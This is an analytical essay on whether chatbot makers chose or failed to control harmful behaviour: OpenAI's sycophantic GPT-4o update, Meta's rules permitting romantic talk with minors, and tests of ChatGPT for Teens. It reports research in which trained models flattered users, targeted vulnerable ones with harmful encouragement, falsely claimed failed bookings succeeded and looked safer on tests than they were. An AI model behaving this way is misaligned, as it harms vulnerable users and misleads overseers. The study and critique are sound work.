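The best support for the engagement theory comes from outside the lawsuit. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which its product chief, Nick Turley, says was controversial internally. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure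 of success. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman promised a friendlier ChatGPT on X and wrote that this was "not because we are usage-maxxing".

An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair reason to track it, but return rates rise both when the product helps someone with his work and when a lonely person cannot stop using it. In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed them,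 since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it gave OpenAI a reason not to assume that more use is good.

Some employees had seen the problem much earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its language model around 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

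Campaigners go further and say the business model made the harm certain. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against addictive technology, calls Adam's death "the inevitable outcome of an industry focused on market dominance". The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar argument, attributing another user's death to "deliberate design choices" by a company racing for dominance.

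No one has shown that the harmful behaviour was inevitable. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list commercial incentives, short design cycles and training for engagement among the likely causes of harmful traits in companion chatbots. They give the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement, but they present these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

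### Meta's written permission

An internal Meta document shows that the company chose to allow some of this behaviour. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 on the document, which was called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and ran to more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

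Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit sexualized role play between adults and minors. He also admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Given the list of people who approved the document, it is hard to believe that such a detailed rulebook contradicted Meta's policies by oversight, though large companies do produce contradictory rules. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about chatbots in 2023, took the late revision as evidence that the company has no regard for child safety, in a letter published by his office.

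When a chatbot flirted with a teenager in ways these standards allowed, it did what the people training it had agreed to accept. These conversations therefore do not show whether Meta can control a model.

Suicide is a different case, because nothing in the published excerpts of Meta's rulebook permits encouraging it. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told senators about tests by Common Sense Media, where he directs AI programmes. Testers used accounts registered as belonging to teenagers. Even when they wrote plainly about self-harm or suicide, only about one conversation in five led to a suitable crisis response. Common Sense Media sent Meta the results before publishing them and heard back only from the company's crisis communications team. Torney says other AI companies usually respond through their safety staff, and he credits them with "at least good faith efforts"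 at safeguards. Since even this severe critic distinguishes Meta from its competitors, it would be a mistake to treat Meta's rulebook as evidence of what OpenAI intended.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is the best-documented episode in the dispute, because OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake and employees later described the same events to reporters.

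In training, OpenAI scores each response on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each of these reward signals shapes the chatbot's behaviour.

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model handled memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when they tested it alone. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the combination weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The wording suggests that the model already leaned towards flattery and that the old mix of rewards had been restraining it.

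Engineers produced many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the version that brings people back is a mild form of optimizing for engagement, even if no engineer included return visits in the reward.

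None of the OpenAI tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made that work part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

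People noticed a problem that the tests missed, and by employees' accounts they identified it more precisely than OpenAI says. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had reported that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss the model's sycophancy.

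A few experts disliked the model's manner, but it scored well and users liked it. OpenAI then chose to release the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained at once about the model's absurd praise. OpenAI rewrote the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

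The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an older version because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model that the chief executive had publicly criticized as too flattering.

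GG also matters for Adam Raine, who died after OpenAI released GG but before HH existed. In March, Altman received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had, and he asked colleagues to look into them. So OpenAI had an early sign of trouble while Adam was still alive, though probably not enough to show what was wrong.

The episode supports Soares on one point. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI's training produced a sycophantic model anyway, which meets the definition of an alignment failure. The episode also supports the Raines, because OpenAI chose the new reward, released the model despite its own testers' doubts, and then kept a flattering version because of its other strengths.

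### How a reward for approval produces flattery

A small invented example shows how a company can get flattery without asking for it. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that her best friend ignored her at lunch and that she will never speak to the friend again. The chatbot can give a frank reply, which suggests asking the friend what happened, or a flattering one, which congratulates the student on knowing her own worth. The developers' main signal scores the frank reply at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.6. A second signal predicts how much the student will approve, with 0.4 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. Training rewards the total:

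total = main score + *w* × approval score

where *w* is the weight that the developers give to approval. The replies tie when 0.8 + 0.4*w* = 0.6 + 0.9*w*, which is at *w* = 0.4.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Frank reply's total | Flattering reply's total | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 95% |

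The last column assumes that the two replies start out equally likely and that the penalty weight is again 0.1. Under the best strategy, the odds of the flattering reply are then e^(10 × its lead in total reward).

In every row, the developers' main signal still ranks the frank reply higher, and they could honestly say they wanted that reply. They have only raised the weight of a measure that is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the share of flattering replies, even though the developers have not decided to reward flattery.

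Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of training on human feedback. They consider users who hold a false belief and ask when training makes a model more likely to endorse it. If training pressure is weak, then approximately

change in agreement = *β* × Cov(agreement, reward)

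where *β* is the strength of the pressure and the covariance runs over the replies the model gives before training. Agreement therefore grows when replies that endorse the false belief earn more on average than replies that correct it. If the model almost never endorses the belief to begin with, training has little to amplify. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

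### What researchers knew, and what they have learned since

Researchers had described this danger well before OpenAI added its new signal. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five tailored their answers to the user. When a user questioned a correct answer, the older of two Claude models wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

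To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, they analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from human preference data that Anthropic used in training. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

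The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, a network that scores answers in place of human raters. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a reply that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it. The network scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the network usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure may reflect good writing as much as agreement, because the endorsements were the most persuasive that the researchers could select from thousands of attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons.

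Optimizing against this network increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Sharma and colleagues also found that the model was already sycophantic before this stage of training began.

A year later, an experiment came much closer to what OpenAI would do in April 2025. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. The four settings were conversations about personal problems such as substance abuse, requests for advice about a risky step, trip booking with a faulty tool, and conversations about politics.

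The model started out safe in nearly all of these conversations. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the personal-problem setting vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

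The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked well. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no problem.

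This study used only simulated users, and the researchers described the vulnerable ones in ways that suggested gullibility or dependence, which made them easier to identify than real people would be. The study therefore cannot show that GPT-4o learned to target anyone. It does show how a product can please most of the people who try it and still be dangerous to a few, so OpenAI's tests on small groups of users offered little reassurance. The study was published five months before the April update, so the risk of training on thumbs-up ratings was already public.

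More recent work complicates the claim that sycophancy comes from training on human approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies their developers had released after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were trained to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. On a test of how readily a model protects a user's self-image, one model went from 52.9% to 83.9% during the imitation stage, and then to only 87.9% after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

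Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' tastes. That moves some of the blame back to the companies, though a company can choose a vast collection of examples that happens to contain a lot of validation without intending to train for it. The finding may not apply to GPT-4o, because the three models did not learn from live ratings by their own users, and OpenAI blames that kind of signal for making an already flattering model worse.

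Human preferences also vary with who gives them and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, measured how much more likely people were to prefer the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. Across three collections of human choices, the gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and people often preferred agreement where it was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in a collection from recruited annotators in five countries. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is more like the public website, so its ratings probably also favour agreement with invalid claims.

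Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The Raines' lawyers say memory was one of the features that made GPT-4o dangerous, and this result gives their claim some experimental support. OpenAI had observed in 2025 that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

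Eighteen months after the April update, researchers still disagreed about what causes sycophancy, so OpenAI probably did not design it in detail. But a company can select for a trait without understanding it. Dog breeders produced retrievers long before anyone knew about genes, by breeding from the dogs they liked. OpenAI similarly kept the version of GPT-4o that users came back to.

### Which harms the companies chose

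The teen cases differ in how far the company chose to allow the harm. Sexualized talk with minors is the clearest example of a company allowing it, at least at Meta. No court has established what Character.AI knowingly allowed between its chatbots and children. Premise 1 is false wherever a company's rules allowed the behaviour. It may still hold for conversations that broke Meta's stated ban on sexualized role play, but Meta enforced the ban inconsistently, so even those conversations are poor evidence that it could not prevent them.

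Sycophantic validation is mainly a side effect of objectives that companies chose for other reasons. OpenAI wanted users to like ChatGPT and come back to it, but the resulting chatbot praised bad ideas and fuelled anger, violating OpenAI's own written rule. OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be warm and willing to listen, and the harmful replies often took these traits too far.

Premise 1 is strongest for the encouragement of suicide, which went against explicit instructions. No company document that has come to light permits it, and OpenAI's rules prohibited it. Yet OpenAI had also instructed the model to stay in the conversation and be understanding, and had trained it to please. The family's lawyers call the combined instructions an "unresolvable contradiction". That goes too far, since a good counsellor keeps a suicidal person talking without endorsing suicide. But doing both is hard, and OpenAI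 left it to a model that it had apparently tested mostly on single questions.

### Chosen aims and unmastered effects

The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI chose what to reward but did not fully control the results. This explains why the company's written rules banned sycophancy while its training encouraged it, and why a model that users preferred in testing embarrassed the company within a weekend. On this view, Soares and the Raines are both partly right. The family can prove a defective design by showing that OpenAI chose the features, and Soares's argument requires only that the company did not intend the worst replies.

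OpenAI could have foreseen the effects, since Krueger's tests, the published research and the company's own testers had all pointed to the danger. It had no measurement of how bad this particular model was, partly because it had not made one a condition of release. Once it knew, it was able to act. It withdrew HH within days, but kept GG because it valued that model's other abilities.

So premise 1 holds only in a narrower form. OpenAI did not want its chatbot to encourage a suicidal teenager, but it chose aims and rules that made such replies more likely, and it had been warned. The premise does not hold at all for the romantic conversations Meta's chatbots had with minors.

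The narrower premise supports the inference less than Soares's wording does. If OpenAI released a flattering model because it had no test for flattery, the episode is stronger evidence about its priorities than about the limits of engineering. Advocates can answer that the next unwanted effect of training will not have a test either, because nobody will have thought of it. OpenAI partly concedes this in its longer account of the update, where it writes that its evaluations "won't catch everything". But that answer applies to effects nobody expected, and sycophancy was not very surprising.

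Internal records could still support either explanation. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 what OpenAI's research and messages showed about sycophancy before the update, and who had approved the release. If the Raines' lawyers obtain messages in which managers discuss keeping distressed users in conversation because it raised usage, that would show OpenAI chose far more of the behaviour than it admitted in its post-mortems. Messages showing that staff believed their safeguards worked would strengthen Soares's account of Adam Raine's case.

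## Whether the companies' repairs have worked

OpenAI has had strong reasons to stop such replies since Adam Raine's parents sued, whatever it intended while he was alive. Its conduct since then is therefore a better test of premises 2 and 3 than its conduct before the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's repairs, August 2025 to May 2026

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The chatbot might correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had let some content through, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

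This is close to what Soares describes, a model that departs from its training where it matters most. But OpenAI had identified the conditions that cause the fault, and engineers can usually make progress on a fault they can reproduce.

OpenAI had already made some progress on flattery with GPT-5, which more than halved the rate of sycophantic replies on the company's own test. In the launch announcement, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, OpenAI said it had collected examples that would normally lead to over-agreement and trained the model not to agree. It also said that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. A company that accepts that risk is making a real effort, which supports premise 2.

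In September OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. The change moved these conversations to a better model without fixing the faulty one.

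A repair to the default model followed on 3 October, the date that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives for an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported the results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each of three areas, an automatic grader measured how often the model's replies met OpenAI's guidelines:

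| Subject of the test conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate in the first row does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company estimated that the rate of replies falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers on this subject from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so some psychiatrists would object to some replies even if the model got a perfect score.

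OpenAI also built a new set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. Taken alone, that figure suggests in two months the company had largely fixed the weakness it admitted in August.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update for cases where danger becomes clear only gradually. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user said earlier, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later chat. OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

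OpenAI does not give the starting scores, but no score can exceed 100%. A score that rose by half therefore cannot have started above 67%, and one that rose by 39% cannot have started above 72%. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, these maximums are lower.) This means that before the update, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long test conversations and more than a quarter of the cases spread over several chats.

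That is consistent with the earlier figure of 95%, because the tests were different. OpenAI illustrated its October result with conversations in which a user asks for dangerous instructions. Such requests are easier to recognize than a risk that builds up from small hints. In both years, the company improved on what it had just learned to measure, and a harder test then revealed more failures.

### Character.AI withdraws its product

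On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its Characters by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then.

Character.AI exercised control here by withdrawing the product from minors, which prevents the chatbot from harming those who can no longer open it, even if its developers understand it poorly. The decision weakens any version of premise 3 on which the company was unable to stop the behaviour, because Character.AI could have closed the service to minors before Sewell Setzer used it.

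But an advocate can reasonably point out that Character.AI, under great pressure to make its chatbots safe for teenagers, chose to stop offering them to teenagers. That may mean the company did not know how to make them safe, or that closing the service to teenagers was cheaper than trying. To enforce the closure, the company must also be able to tell a 14-year-old from an adult, and the closure does not change how the chatbots behave towards adults.

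### The independent tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept its teenage users and, on 18 August 2026, announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that switches on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. It uses the same underlying model as ordinary ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested it and published the results on 7 October in a report also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer something safe.

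The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, some of them linked to a parent's account. They also set up accounts with a stated age of 19 to see whether ChatGPT would detect a child posing as an adult. For the mental health tests, they used 390 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

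**Parental alerts.** OpenAI promises to notify a linked parent in certain high-risk situations. The testers opened more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent and played four teenagers: a bereaved 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts and an abusive father, a 13-year-old who self-harms, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one included explicit disclosures, but no alert arrived.

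Parents did receive alerts about the accounts that the institute had used for weeks of crisis testing, but only four. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within the hour but did not give the time of the conversation.

**Crisis referrals.** After the launch, ChatGPT offered some resource in 74% of the cases that called for one, compared with 77% before. That drop is about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%, and the change varied enormously by subject:

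| Subject | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

A hotline is not always the best answer, and ChatGPT urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult more often than before (94%, up from 87%). The institute's clinicians also thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. Still, probably no one at OpenAI wanted hotlines to nearly disappear from replies about depression.

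The chatbot also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, almost every reply to a serious disclosure included a question, often a check on whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13% did. OpenAI may have been trying to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations, a habit the Raines' lawyers complain about, and unintentionally removed the safety checks along with other questions. That is a guess, and the institute warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

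OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid the model to suggest that it has personal feelings for them. The testers sent 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts for users aged 13 and 17. The replies after the launch were mostly the same as before, sometimes almost word for word. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged their concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

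Study mode is supposed to tutor students instead of doing their homework. But teenagers could choose "Show me the answer", or get around the study hours their parents had set by deleting one word from a message.

**Age detection.** Testers posing as children sent about 1,000 prompts from the 19-year-olds' accounts over seven days. None switched to the teen version, even after a tester wrote that she was 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

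OpenAI disputes much of this, and its fullest reply appears in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). The company says that much of the alert testing was done before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It says that age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. It also says that it deliberately lets users leave study hours, and that its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources reaching under-18s over the same period.

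OpenAI raised a serious objection when it reviewed a draft, telling the institute that linking takes about three hours. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and some for more. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked long enough "and still provided no notifications". Only accounts linked that long can be used to judge the alerts, and the institute does not say how many there were. Its theory that alerts depend on weeks of history is also uncertain, because the accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time. Still, OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help pages only after the tests, so parents had no way to know about it either.

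A seven-day test cannot show that an age-detection system fails if the system may need 14 days. But it is odd for the system to need more evidence from a user who has said she is 13, when a mistake would only mean that an adult has to verify her age. The hotline data do not answer the institute's criticism, because total referrals can rise while many serious disclosures still get none. The institute found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed them, and replies like those would raise OpenAI's total.

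OpenAI released its own report on teenage use the same day. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) says the report found that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of them would have stopped anyway. The institute's testers saw two such reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

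Both sides have some interest in the result. OpenAI is defending a product, and Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. If anything, that funding would have encouraged Common Sense Media to judge OpenAI more gently.

### What still goes wrong, and why

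ChatGPT generally did not give the testers instructions for suicide or self-harm, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role play. These results matter more for premise 3 than the harsh rating, which obscures them, because such instructions and role play are among the gravest things that the Raines and Megan Garcia allege. The remaining failures were mostly omissions, such as a missing hotline or alert, and an overly friendly manner. The institute's rating was "high risk" a year earlier, but its testers have since added harder tests and warn against reading the two ratings as a trend.

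Some failures look like a lack of effort. Siegel told Fried that the August launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering work behind it. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney, also of Common Sense Media, as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. If OpenAI wrote new rules for teenagers but did little to train the model on them, the model's friendly replies are weak evidence that OpenAI could not have changed its behavior. In one conversation about psychosis, the product interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred, a feature that any competent team could switch off during a crisis.

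Other failures are harder to blame on neglect. A tester asked for a role play in which a woman threatens to harm herself. ChatGPT said it would not role-play such a scene, then began the scene in its next sentence. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's John, it stated a rule and then broke it. Long conversations cannot explain this failure, because the violation came immediately after the rule. The harm is much milder than feeding a delusion, but the failure came more than a year after OpenAI began working on such lapses.

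### Differences between chatbots

When one company's chatbot gives harmful replies much less often than another's, the cause is probably something developers can change, such as the training examples, the weight on user approval, the filters or the amount of testing. Every company starts by training a neural network on human text, so if that made harmful replies unavoidable, all their chatbots should produce them at about the same rate. If the cause is something developers can change, the company with the worse chatbot could copy the better one.

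In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Tim Hua had one model play nine users with increasingly severe symptoms of psychosis in conversations with eleven other models. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o. Companies have since replaced these models, so his ranking no longer describes current chatbots, but it shows how much chatbots from the same period could differ. In 2026, *Killer Apps* tested how chatbots respond to users who appear to be planning violence, and most, but not all, of the chatbots failed.

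When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. OpenAI may have reasons to set a higher threshold for alerting parents, since ChatGPT has vastly more users and a false alarm could be dangerous for a child with an abusive parent, but it cannot plausibly claim that fast alerts are beyond current technology.

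The companies look more alike on subtler problems. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI have improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But when it released the study, Common Sense Media (2025) said that all four consistently failed to recognize other conditions that affect young people. This shared failure may be technically hard to fix, or none of the companies may have worked on it. The jump from 27% to 92% on OpenAI's own psychosis tests makes neglect the likelier explanation for at least part of the failure.

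### Lowering a rate and guaranteeing an outcome

This evidence suggests that companies can make harmful replies rarer. But advocates who draw conclusions about superintelligence are usually asking for an assurance that a particular outcome will never happen.

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated a year earlier, that is 1.5 million people a week. Suppose that a small share of them receive a dangerous reply. The shares below are invented:

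| Share who receive a dangerous reply | People per week | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 780,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 150 | 7,800 |
| 0.0001% | 1 or 2 | 78 |

Going from the top row to the third would prevent 99% of the failures and spare hundreds of thousands of people, but the remaining cases would still be enough to produce many news stories and lawsuits.

A guarantee is much further off. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *N* cases without a single failure is

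(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

At 1.5 million people a week, *N* is 78 million a year. For even a 50% chance of a year without a dangerous reply, *p* would have to be about one in 113 million.

No practical test could confirm a rate that low. If testers see no failures in *n* attempts, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Testing 4,000 prompts without a failure, about the size of the institute's whole study, would rule out rates above 0.075%, but a rate just under that could still mean 1,100 people a week.

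Premise 3 is almost certainly true if "the behaviour persisted" means that some dangerous replies still occur, but the same would be true of any imperfect product used this widely. If it means that companies tried and could not make much difference, the evidence since August 2025 is against it. Flattery fell by more than half on OpenAI's test, bad replies about suicide fell by about as much in the clinicians' comparison, and the independent testers could not get the sexual role play they asked for.

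### What would count against the argument

All of these improvements are consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's August 2025 prediction that patches would suppress the symptoms and leave the cause in place.

The obvious objection to this argument is that any outcome would seem to confirm it. If chatbots keep flattering vulnerable people, proponents can say companies cannot control them, and if the chatbots stop, proponents can say companies have only hidden the symptom. Such reasoning risks breaking a rule of probability that Yudkowsky himself has written about, called "conservation of expected evidence". Under this rule, if seeing something would make a theory more likely, failing to see it must make the theory less likely.

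Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the theory that models have strange drives. She thinks flattery has a 90% chance of surviving a year of repairs if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If the flattery survives, her confidence in the theory should rise to 60%. If it disappears, her confidence should fall to 20%, because she thought disappearance was four times as likely if the theory was false. She can avoid that fall only by deciding that the theory never predicted survival, but then survival would not have been evidence for it.

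This applies to part of the supplement's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares present the months of failed repairs as important evidence, so they should lose some confidence when repairs succeed. The loss may be small, since they said in advance that they expected the repairs to work eventually.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that their theory makes other predictions. A doctor who says that a painkiller will lower a fever without curing the infection can still be proved wrong, because she also expects the infection to cause other symptoms. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that when companies suppress one strange behaviour, another will appear. That forecast could fail, but they set no deadline for it and do not say how strange a new behaviour has to be. Companies constantly release new products and journalists look hard for faults, so something will always turn up that could count as confirmation.

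How far a repair extends beyond the cases used in training would be a sharper test. Mounk thought chatbots fail suicidal users because pleasing the user wrongly takes priority over safety. If so, training that puts safety first should help wherever the two aims conflict, including in situations the developers never thought of. If training instead produces a fragile approximation of the intended goal, the repair should work on cases like those in training and quickly become less effective on others.

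An outside group could test this by writing two sets of conversations before a company begins a repair. The company would receive one set to train on. The other would stay secret and cover different territory, such as other languages, other kinds of vulnerability, or a long project on which the user slowly becomes dependent. After the repair, the group would compute

spread = (fall in failure rate on the secret set) / (fall in failure rate on the shared set)

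The spread is the drop in failures on the secret set divided by the drop on the shared set. A value near 1 would favour Mounk, and one near 0 would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. If failures fell from 40% to 5% on the shared set and from 40% to 12% on the secret set, the spread would be 28/35, or 0.8, and it would be hard to call the repair a patch.

Nobody has published such a test for teenage users. The existing results slightly favour the view that the repairs are patches. After OpenAI's October 2025 repair, ChatGPT did very well on one kind of long conversation, but before May 2026 it was still failing at least a third of another kind. In the institute's tests, hotline referrals rose sharply for substance use and nearly disappeared for depression, which one would not expect from a model that had learned to help teenagers in trouble generally. But OpenAI picks test conversations because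 its models fail them, so each new test was bound to start with a poor score. The institute's tests also measured the effect of new settings and instructions more than the effect of new training. A secret set of test conversations, fixed in advance, would avoid the first problem, and running it before and after a training change would avoid the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect new failures to keep appearing after each repair only until AIs are smart enough to fake the behaviour that engineers are looking for. After that, a perfect score on this test could mean either that the model was safe or that it had recognized the test, and the two sides would need evidence from inside the network to tell which.

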